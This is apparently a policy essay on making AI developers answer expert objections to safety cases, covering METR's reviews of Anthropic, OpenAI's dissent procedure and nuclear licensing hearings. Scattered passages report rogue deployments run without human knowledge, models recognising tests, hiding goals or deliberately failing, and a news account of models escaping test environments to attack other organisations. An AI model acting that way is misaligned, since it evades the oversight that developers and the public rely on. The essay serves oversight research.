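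Researchers disagreed about priorities in an informal survey on AI safety cases. Its author emailed people working on them, published replies from Clymer and one anonymous expert, and filled in the rest from published work. Asked whether safety cases should be a large focus of AI governance, the anonymous expert said probably yes, because developers who want to release potentially unsafe AI should have to argue that it is safe enough. Clymer, whose own paper proposed one of the more demanding procedures, nevertheless preferred risk reports and transparency in the near term, since safety cases take more work and would restrict development more, which makes it harder to win political support for them. The survey also included Greenblatt's case for risk reports and the view of another safety researcher, Buck Shlegeris, that the field concentrates too much on scenarios in which people are willing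 to accept very burdensome safety measures. With two direct replies, the survey can't show what most experts think, and none of its questions covered a duty to answer objections.

### Evaluators with their own questions

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' claims. She considers the claims too vague to verify or disprove, and thinks no company's public claims cover all the important questions about loss of control. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, developing and testing their own hypotheses. She also wants them to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other scientists can check the investigators' judgement as well as the company's.

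METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an example of evaluators reaching their own judgement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

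A duty to answer would have produced this finding only if a critic had already thought of the question and the company had investigated it. The evaluators could also look at several companies at once, and at unreleased models. But they depended on the companies' goodwill. METR discloses that any company could have left the exercise silently before approving the use of its information, and that the evaluators sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Although the final report did not need the companies' approval, they were not obliged to respond to it.

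Independent judgement and a duty to answer go together well, because the evaluator finds a problem and the company then has to explain in writing what it will do about it. Evaluators can also combine their own investigations with reviews of what a company writes, as METR did in November 2026 when it published its assessment of Anthropic's research together with a review of the company's risk report. The main drawback is that evaluators are scarce, and reading replies leaves them less time for new investigations.

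### Audits, vetoes and lawsuits

An auditor, whose job is narrower than an evaluator's, checks whether a company's statements are true or whether it has followed a standard. If the company replies to a critic that its model mentioned being tested in fewer than 1 in 1,000 reasoning records, an auditor can check that figure, which the critic usually can't do. Auditing the factual claims in replies would make a duty to answer considerably more useful.

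An audit of the whole safety case is harder, because there is no accepted standard to audit it against. Greenblatt considers companies' safety policies so weak and vague that checking compliance with them isn't enough. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026) describes doubts about both the science and the independence of outside evaluators in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An auditor might therefore certify that every number in the safety case is correct but miss a failure in the argument that critics are better placed to notice.

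Named people with a veto can block a plan without having to win an argument. Suppose the company's head of safety and two outside directors can each block the plan to give staff the new model. One of them looks at the 50 caught attempts, suspects that the model wasn't really trying, and refuses to sign. The company can't overcome that refusal by writing a better reply, and if all three do sign, everyone knows who accepted the risk. But the people with the veto may never hear the best objections, and they may need the company's goodwill to keep their positions. A duty to answer could help with the first problem by putting the objections and replies in front of them. They could also be required to explain in writing why they signed despite any remaining doubts, so that a named person would be responsible for accepting each one.

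Liability gives a company a financial reason to look for dangers that no critic has thought of. Nobody has to judge a technical argument before release, because courts can wait until they know what went wrong. But a company can't pay out more than its assets and insurance, and nobody could sue after human extinction, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters.

A duty to answer objections would help victims who sue the company for negligence. An objection on file shows that the company knew about the danger, and its reply shows what it did in response. But this also gives the company's lawyers more reason to keep the reply vague. Strict liability, under which the company pays for the damage however careful it was, would ease this conflict, because an honest admission would no longer decide whether it had to pay.

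## How AI developers treat expert objections now

Whether a requirement is worthwhile depends partly on what companies do without one, and they already do a fair amount. Anthropic sends parts of its risk reports to outside reviewers, and OpenAI has published guidelines under which a colleague argues against the safety case for a training run and the training team has to respond. But the companies designed these arrangements themselves and could drop them with few legal obstacles.

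### What the law asks for

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has required large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by saying it used no evaluators, and the law doesn't require developers to reply to evaluators' criticism.

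The act's rules on employees come closest to a duty to answer objections. Safety staff can report a serious danger anonymously inside the company, which must then update them every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. The act does not give this right to outside experts who find a flaw in the safety argument.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company will find it harder to ignore a legally required auditor than a reviewer it invited. But an audit requirement does not by itself entitle other experts to a reply, and one audit a year would have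 to cover several model releases.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. With some exceptions, signatories commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. They also commit to telling the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable, what would make that reasoning fail, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to go ahead. The AI Office could then ask about a particular objection, but the company could still say that it had considered the objection and gone ahead anyway, and the critic might never see what the company wrote.

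In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the Californian and European rules. The framework applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and only in some cases to models it uses internally. An expert who objects to how OpenAI is training an unreleased model would therefore often have to rely on the company's voluntary rules. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, though bills are pending.

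### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR are probably the best public record of how a frontier developer responds to critics of its safety arguments. They began with Anthropic's October 2025 pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In the report, Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

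The pilot report says that its team largely agreed with the reviewers' concerns but did not endorse every one. A blanket statement like this would satisfy a duty to publish objections, but hardly a duty to respond to them, because readers can't tell which concerns the team rejected or why. METR thought its own procedure would not hold up against a developer who tried to game it.

In the next exchange, Anthropic gave substantive answers. METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice, first in the version of 11 February 2026 and then in a version that Anthropic shared on 3 March. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, so Anthropic seems to have replied at least partly by revising the report.

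Anthropic also replied in private. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the March version, records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and notes which answers changed METR's mind. METR wanted to know, for instance, how far the model's training tasks rewarded it for seeking power. Anthropic sent further results from an automated scan of those tasks, and METR downgraded its objection from "significant" to "minor". The scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but people at Anthropic had checked that these looked no more worrying than the others. METR dropped another objection after Anthropic explained why the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models.

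Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In a private answer to METR, it then said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undetected mistakes.

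These exchanges support the argument that critics need facts only the developer has, since METR weakened or dropped some of its objections as soon as Anthropic supplied such facts. But Anthropic left this information out of the risk report. METR's readers learn that it dropped its objection about refusals, but not what Anthropic told it, so other experts can't check whether METR was right to drop it.

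Anthropic did not satisfy METR on two larger points. METR thought the evidence that the model was well aligned was weak, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested and other testing had found misbehaviour that the alignment assessment missed. METR also saw little evidence of what the model could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees, which METR doubted would detect dangerous new abilities, and made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. METR was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its testers, but agreed with the other three main claims and the overall conclusion.

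METR graded each objection by how likely it was to affect the report's key conclusion, and put none in the top category. This grading is close to the test for a material objection. If a rule had required Anthropic to answer only material objections, the company could have declined to answer every point METR raised, including the ones it resolved in private. A rule that filters objections this strictly could produce less discussion than Anthropic volunteered.

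METR's review also came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6, which had already been publicly available for weeks. METR agreed with Anthropic partly because those weeks had passed without a major incident, and it wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without that evidence.

In May 2026 METR (2026) was harsher. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think the report adequately supported this. Anthropic had leaned on a staff survey with too few respondents and too coarse a choice of answers, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully, which might be dangerous too. (METR had criticised Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey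 in March as well, but Anthropic wrote the February report before that, so this is no sign that it ignored the criticism.)

METR accepted the Anthropic Risk Report's conclusion about risks from automated R&D, but probably would have rejected it based on the report's evidence alone. It relied on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field. Anthropic planned changes, which METR took into account in its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, but METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

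By that point Anthropic had met any duty to respond. If it had been required to satisfy an independent judge, it would have had to try again, even though the judge already believed the risk was very low. The extra work could be worthwhile even for a model that both sides considered safe enough, because a company that reaches the right conclusion through a bad argument may reach the wrong one next time.

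### The August report and its reviewers

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's implications for cybersecurity, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but was less confident in it because its models had reached the top of its best tests.

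Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than Anthropic believes, and may recognise tests more often. Both limitations resemble objections METR raised in March. By listing them, Anthropic came close to treating them as residual doubts, which is a legitimate way to answer a critic. But its models had also become more capable since March, and it may have reached the same view without METR's help.

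Zvi Mowshowitz was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits Anthropic with volunteering a good deal of new and sometimes alarming material. This is evidence against the need for compulsion, at least for companies that behave as Anthropic did.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report in October. They worked only from the internal version and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

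The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An expert who read only the public version would have had less reason to object, so requiring Anthropic to answer outside experts would not have exposed the problem unless some of them could also see the internal version. Anthropic commented on the review before publication, and the reviewers made small changes in response but kept all their conclusions.

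METR had much better access for the assessment it published on 5 November. Anthropic provided data on its training runs, computing power, unreleased models and forecasts, and let METR interview staff. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

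The October reviewers saw relatively little, and Anthropic redacted nothing. In November, METR saw a great deal but had to leave out most of its best evidence. Two reviews are limited evidence, but companies will probably want to withhold more from the public when they have shown more to the reviewer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that it has a stronger case than the one it could publish. Experts who think METR's estimate is too high or too low can therefore argue only with the weaker, published version.

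METR's work was relevant to a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the automation of AI research could plausibly explain the increase. In the first week of November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra took no part in her METR colleagues' assessment, but after reading the results she concluded that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

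The timing doesn't show that METR changed Anthropic's mind, because Anthropic had its own data and had called the threshold imminent the same week METR published. The wording also meant that the company could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting Cotra's reading of the evidence. It left open METR's separate suggestion that the July models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Under a duty to respond, Anthropic would have had to address that suggestion directly.

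Still, the filing is a clear, dated statement that people can hold the company to, and US law penalises misleading claims to investors in such documents. Critics of a duty to answer worry that legal exposure makes companies vague. This company was fairly specific despite plenty of legal exposure, though about only a sentence's worth of material.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An objection that arrives after a release can't influence it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in September 2026, when he committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would report incidents, check whether the company follows its safety practices, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly made a similar commitment on 12 September.

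Embedded evaluators could notice that the testers used an old version of a model and say so before the company relied on the result, without filing a formal objection. If they can talk to the engineers every day, they may get better answers than a critic who sends a letter. But Amodei's description of the role doesn't include a right to a written reply, and other experts have nothing to read when a concern is settled in conversation.

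Amodei compared the arrangement with banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. But Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules that apply to accountants.

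METR's record is partial evidence against this. METR wrote that the February report did not support its own conclusion and that Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have written either. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all of its 2026 reviews, and nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use.

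Anthropic's policy does not settle the matter in advance either, because the company can rewrite it. Zvi Mowshowitz therefore concludes that the whole arrangement rests on trust. He trusts Anthropic to do mostly what it believes is right, but this offers little reassurance to an expert who thinks Anthropic is mistaken about what is right.

### Compulsory dissent at OpenAI

OpenAI's approach addresses a gap in Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for doing tasks well, and many worries about models learning to cheat or deceive concern this stage. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings surprises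 that make AI harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Bu Shuqing describes OpenAI's procedure. Once the safety case is complete, a colleague writes a dissenting report on any holes in the argument, with an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The safety case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the training run.

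Suppose the safety case relies on the 50 caught attempts from the invented example, and the dissenting colleague writes that the model may have failed on purpose. The training team has to reply. If the chief scientist finds the reply unconvincing, the run stops, even if the head of research disagrees. Of the four strengths of duty, this is closest to the strongest, in which the decision waits until a judge is satisfied. But these judges work for the company that wants the model, and the critic probably ranks below all of them.

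OpenAI's guidelines include some checks on safety cases. The leader responsible for a training run also answers for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the safety case, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check it. The company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole. OpenAI also promises to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents. This would help outsiders after an incident, but they would still not see the earlier objections and replies.

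The dissenting colleague in OpenAI's guidelines is assigned to criticize and may not believe the objections they raise. The assignment can make criticism normal and protect the person who delivers it, but a busy engineer may also do a quick review and report only faults that the training team can easily fix. It is too early to say which outcome is more common, because OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

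Some OpenAI employees had raised objections without being asked. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story republished by The Straits Times, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months after the warnings, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments and attacked other organisations. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of the story, OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

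This is probably the best evidence for requiring developers to answer objections, because the employees seem to have identified a real weakness, and the executives' reason for not acting was the schedule. But it is one newspaper's account of a few emails, and it doesn't show that better monitoring would have prevented the escape, or how many other warnings executives received about problems that never occurred.

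OpenAI's new procedure might have helped. If the two employees' concern had been in a dissenting report, the training team would have had to respond, and the head of safety could have stopped the run. But only the colleague who writes the dissenting report is entitled to a response. Other employees with the same concern would still have to persuade that colleague to include it, or email the executives.

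Three OpenAI safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, lost their jobs that autumn. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, they deny leaking a story about AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They say they dealt with outsiders only as part of their jobs, while the company was still working out its rules for such contact. Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident, because the IT department had failed to remove access she no longer needed, and that she reported it within minutes.

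The letter gives one side of an employment dispute. The three wrote it in response to versions of events that were circulating, and it does not set out OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals. They complain that conduct the company had considered normal a month earlier became grounds for sudden dismissal, and that this left their former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure where the limits were. They don't claim that OpenAI fired them for criticising a safety case.

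If Korbak and colleagues are right about the effect, it also applies to the dissenting reports: an employee who is unsure what could get them fired will probably write a milder report, which the training team can answer more easily. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. An outside auditor has less to fear from OpenAI's managers than an employee does, though the company could end the auditor's access too.

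The letter also says that, until the dismissals, OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. This is consistent with the story of the two ignored employees. They could evidently write to top executives and say that the company was making a mistake, but they had no way to make the executives deal with it.

### How often companies respond in public

Emails and dismissals at one company are weak evidence about the industry. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026), tried to count how often AI companies act on outside evaluators' findings. It extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

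Most of these findings gave companies nothing specific to fix. The researchers kept 211 that were unfavourable, rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might point to a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own published safety frameworks. Because the standards were the developers' own, a company can't easily object that it never agreed to worry about such hazards. Of these findings, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk.

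For each of the 179 findings, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate public response. A response counted only if the company had documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response to 154 of them (86%). They could document an effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 findings (19%), and only one case involved binding action.

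The study counted a response only if the company made it public and mentioned the evaluator, so the results don't show that companies ignored 86% of serious warnings. If an evaluator found a way around a model's refusal to discuss pathogens, and the company blocked it the same afternoon without telling anyone, the study would count this as no response. Companies have some good reasons to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help people looking for the next way in. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, the share without any response would fall from 86% to 43%.

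The definition also excludes rebuttals, which matter for safety cases. If a company correctly replied that the evaluator had tested the wrong version or misread the results, the reply would not count because it isn't a mitigation. Anthropic resolved some objections in METR's March review of the Opus 4.6 report by supplying information in private, and such a study would probably miss those answers too. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest findings, which came out only a few months before the study did.

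The number is more useful as a measure of what the public can find out. For about six out of seven serious findings, an outsider can't tell from public statements whether a company fixed the problem, disputed it, accepted the risk or never read the report. Casper and colleagues likewise conclude that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently in a way others can attribute and verify.

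Even a weak duty to respond would fill much of this gap. A company would have to write a few sentences about each serious finding, and could say it had made a fix without describing it. Researchers could then tell which findings companies dispute and which they have dealt with, and would know where to look for remaining problems. The duty would not require an independent judge or delay any release. It also would not make a company fix anything, and a company that had ignored a finding might write that it was looking into it.

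Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. Their data can't show whether such mechanisms would work, because hardly any of the findings they studied were subject to one.

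## Nuclear licensing: a legal right to object

Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, people whose interests a reactor may affect can ask for a hearing on its licence. If they show there is a real dispute, the company has to answer their objection with evidence in front of independent judges. Supporters say these hearings have exposed weaknesses that the industry and its regulator had played down, while the industry complains that they take years and rarely change the outcome. Both descriptions fit some cases, and the best-known successes came under procedures that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since cut back.

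### A contested case from notice to appeal

In July 2005 AmerGen, the owner of the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, asked the NRC to extend the plant's licence by 20 years. A steel shell called the drywell surrounded the reactor and would help contain radioactivity in an accident. Water had leaked into a bed of sand around the bottom of the shell and rusted the steel. In the worst area the steel had thinned from 1.154 inches to about 0.8, and engineers had calculated that it needed to average at least 0.736 inches to be safe from buckling. The sand had been removed and the outside of the shell coated with epoxy in 1992, and AmerGen believed the corrosion had stopped.

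A contested case starts when the NRC publishes a notice that it has accepted an application. Opponents then have 60 days to petition for a hearing. The NRC's rule, *Hearing requests, petitions to intervene, requirements for standing, and contentions*, lets any person "whose interest may be affected" file if they list the objections they want to argue. Six local and environmental groups did so at Oyster Creek.

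Petitioners first have to show standing, meaning that the decision could harm them personally. For a power reactor, living within about 50 miles is usually enough. An engineer who lives 1,000 miles away and has found a fatal flaw in the design does not normally qualify, though a local group can hire that engineer as its expert. The NRC has also been able to admit people without standing, but has almost never done so. According to the NRC's proposed rule *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), licensing boards had done this in only two cases since 2004. In one, the party turned out to have standing anyway, and in the other, the Commission overturned the decision.

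Each objection, or contention, must then pass a test in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's regulations. The petitioner must:

1. state the specific issue of law or fact to be raised or disputed;
2. briefly explain the basis for the contention;
3. show that the issue is within the scope of the proceeding;
4. show that the issue is material to the findings the NRC must make before it can approve the application;
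5. summarise the facts or expert opinions that support the contention, and cite the sources and documents the petitioner will rely on;
6. show a genuine dispute with the applicant, either by identifying the passages of the application that are wrong and explaining why, or by identifying required information that is missing.

A seventh element replaces the sixth in hearings held shortly before a new reactor starts up under a combined construction and operating licence. The petitioner must present initial evidence that the plant has not met, or will not meet, one of the acceptance criteria in its licence. In these hearings, the first element also requires the petitioner to explain how the failure would endanger the public.

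Petitioners generally can't use a contention to challenge the NRC's regulations. The groups at Oyster Creek could argue that AmerGen's inspections did not satisfy the rules on ageing plants, but they would have needed a waiver to argue that the rules were too weak.

A licensing board decides which contentions to admit. Its members, usually a lawyer and two scientists or engineers, work for the NRC but are independent of the staff reviewing the application. Both the applicant and the NRC staff can argue against admitting a contention, and the petitioner can reply.

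The groups' first contention at Oyster Creek was that AmerGen did not plan to measure the thickness of the rusted part of the shell during the extra 20 years. The board admitted it in February 2006. AmerGen then promised to take measurements, so the board dismissed the contention. The groups filed a new contention that the measurements would be too infrequent, and the board admitted that as well. By the time of the hearing, AmerGen planned to measure every four years.

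The parties exchanged documents and written expert testimony, then appeared before the board for two days in September 2007. The shell had 0.064 inches to spare at its thinnest, so it would have had to lose 0.016 inches a year to become too thin between two measurements. AmerGen's experts said it was losing practically nothing. The groups' expert replied that AmerGen had measured too few places, with too much uncertainty, to know how much thickness the shell had to spare.

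The board ruled for AmerGen in December 2007. The losing side could petition the NRC's commissioners for review and then go to a federal court of appeals, and the groups did both. The commissioners upheld the decision in April 2009. The NRC renewed the licence a week later, one day before the old one would have expired, so the plant never had to stop. The court upheld the renewal in 2011.

The objectors officially lost, but by then the plant's owner, AmerGen, had gone from planning no measurements to planning one every four years. It made its first promise about five weeks after the board admitted the first contention. The groups were not the only pressure on the company, because NRC staff were also asking about the same corrosion.

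### Two cases under the older rules

The most influential nuclear hearings in US history were about a safety standard rather than a particular plant. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the emergency core cooling system must flood the reactor with water before the fuel overheats. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without cooling the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, replied that the test equipment was too unlike a reactor to show that real systems would fail. In June 1971 it issued interim criteria for these systems without holding a hearing.

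Opponents raised the problem in one licensing case after another, so the AEC held a single national hearing on the criteria. It began in January 1972, took more than 100 days spread over a year and a half, and produced over 20,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists supplied much of the technical case against the criteria. Its members Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economist, worked with a coalition of local groups.

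The most damaging testimony came from the government's own experts. Opponents obtained internal documents showing some of the AEC's regulatory staff had advised against the interim criteria. Under cross-examination, scientists from government laboratories in Oak Ridge and Idaho said nobody understood enough about how the emergency water would behave to be confident in the calculations. Philip Rittenhouse of Oak Ridge also listed colleagues who shared his doubts.

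The AEC tightened the criteria at the end of 1973. It lowered the maximum permitted temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit, limited how much of the metal could oxidise, and required more cautious assumptions in the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists still thought the criteria inadequate. Later research suggested that the criteria were, if anything, too cautious, and in 1988 the NRC allowed companies to use more realistic calculations. So the dissenters were right that the AEC lacked the evidence for its confidence, even though the cooling systems probably worked better than they feared. The dispute also delayed reactors less than its length suggests, because the AEC kept issuing licences under the interim criteria.

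In the Byron case, a board refused a licence outright. Commonwealth Edison had nearly finished building the first of two reactors near Byron, Illinois, when local groups, including the Rockford League of Women Voters, objected that the company could not show that its contractors had built the plant properly. Much of the dispute concerned Hatfield Electric, the electrical contractor, and whether its inspectors had been qualified to approve the work.

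Commonwealth Edison was already reinspecting a sample of the earlier inspectors' work, after NRC staff had questioned the inspectors' qualifications. The company and the staff wanted the board to leave the matter to them, but the board declined. It had no confidence in the quality of the work, so in January 1984 it refused the operating licence, which no licensing board had done before.

An appeal board decided in May that the licensing board should have heard the results of the reinspection before ruling. At the new hearing, the company presented evidence that the reinspection had found many small defects but none that threatened safety. The licensing board approved the licence in October, nine months after refusing it, and the NRC issued it by the end of the month.

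The Byron case can support either side. If the plant was sound, the refusal delayed Commonwealth Edison's multibillion-dollar investment by months. But in January the board could not have known whether the plant was sound, because the company hadn't yet presented the evidence. The refusal made the company prove in public what it had expected to settle privately with the staff. This improved the evidence for the plant's safety, though it may not have made the plant safer.

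### How the NRC raised the bar

At the time of Byron, petitioners had to state the basis for a contention with reasonable specificity, but did not have to produce evidence for it. Once a board admitted the contention, petitioners could demand documents and question witnesses to find out whether they were right. The NRC thought this let in too much speculation and caused serious delays. In 1989 it added the requirements to cite supporting facts or expert opinions and to show a genuine dispute with the application. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the change in 1990.

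The change matters most to a critic who suspects a problem but has no inside information. Before 1989, a neighbour of the Byron plant who had heard rumours about unqualified inspectors could have used the hearing to obtain the inspectors' training records. Since then, the neighbour would need evidence such as a former inspector's statement to get a hearing at all. This saves applicants from having to answer guesses, but it also protects companies that hide their problems well.

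The NRC's next big change was to what happens after a board admits a contention. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) describes the agency's effort, begun in 1983, to stop settling technical disputes through trials. The 2004 rule made informal hearings the normal procedure for most reactor licences. Parties must disclose relevant documents but can no longer question the other side's witnesses before the hearing. At the hearing, the judges ask most of the questions, and the parties can suggest some. A party can cross-examine a witness only if the board agrees that this is necessary for an adequate record. Opponents went to court again, and another appeals court upheld the rule in December 2004.

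Judges with technical training may well ask better questions about corrosion than a lawyer would, but the core-cooling hearings are the best argument against relying entirely on such judges. The laboratory scientists worked for the same government as the AEC, and their doubts came out because opponents had the documents and a strong motive to keep asking. An informal hearing could have drawn out such testimony only if the judges had known what to ask or had let the opponents ask questions.

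Even informal hearings require a lawyer's skills. In its 2026 proposal, the NRC complained that representatives without legal training often filed documents that the rules did not allow and made arguments that a board could not consider. It therefore proposed requiring organisations to hire lawyers. Dissenting scientists would presumably have the same trouble with a procedure modelled on this one.

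### How often objections succeed and what they cost

The NRC says that boards reject most contentions. But a petition can contain several, and it needs only one admissible contention to get a hearing. *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, summarises the agency's latest estimates. The NRC expects about 15 licensing proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. It expects to grant the requests in about 60% of them, with about a third reaching a hearing on the evidence. The other disputes end earlier, for instance because the applicant supplies the missing information.

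Before the latest reforms, the NRC estimated that these disputes cost applicants, petitioners and the agency a combined $59.9 million a year, or about $4 million for each proceeding with a hearing request. Applicants spent an average of 3,925 hours on each proceeding, roughly two years of one person's work. These costs are substantial for a small group of objectors but minor compared with the price of a reactor.

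Delay is usually more expensive. The NRC's non-binding schedule allowed about nine months for the evidence stage, and the average case took substantially longer. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), a reprint of an agency announcement, says that hearings often took years. But a hearing can last much longer than the delay it causes. The Oyster Creek dispute lasted more than three years without stopping anything. A nine-month hearing can delay a new reactor by nine months if everything else is ready, or not at all if the builders are two years behind.

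Much of the delay arose because the NRC generally began hearings on the evidence only after its staff had finished their review, so a dispute that the board could have settled in the first year was still unresolved at the end. The delay is a reason to hold hearings earlier, but only a weak reason to abolish them.

None of these figures measures safety. Counting successful contentions wouldn't measure it either, because the contention that changed AmerGen's plans was dismissed. Many other contentions concern environmental reviews, where agencies have traditionally had a separate duty to discuss opposing views, and winning one of those doesn't necessarily make a reactor safer. The evidence for a safety benefit therefore comes mainly from individual cases, and people remember the dramatic ones.

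### Dissent without a trial

NRC employees who disagree with the agency's technical position can instead file a differing professional opinion. A small panel of colleagues who weren't involved in the original decision then investigates, and the employee can suggest one of its members. A senior manager reads the panel's report and decides in writing. An employee who still disagrees can appeal, usually to the agency's top career official.

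Michael Peck used this procedure in 2013. He had been the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where geologists had recently learned more about several nearby earthquake faults. Peck argued that the licence required the plant's owner to show that important equipment would survive the shaking these faults could cause. He said the owner had not shown this and that the reactors should shut down until it did. The panel and the manager who made the decision disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014.

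Peck received a detailed answer from people who understood the subject, without having to show standing or hire a lawyer. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring had no right to a similar answer. But NRC managers judged Peck's complaint about the NRC's own position, and he could not take it to an independent board. The public had little chance to assess the answer until the Associated Press reported on the dispute in August 2014.

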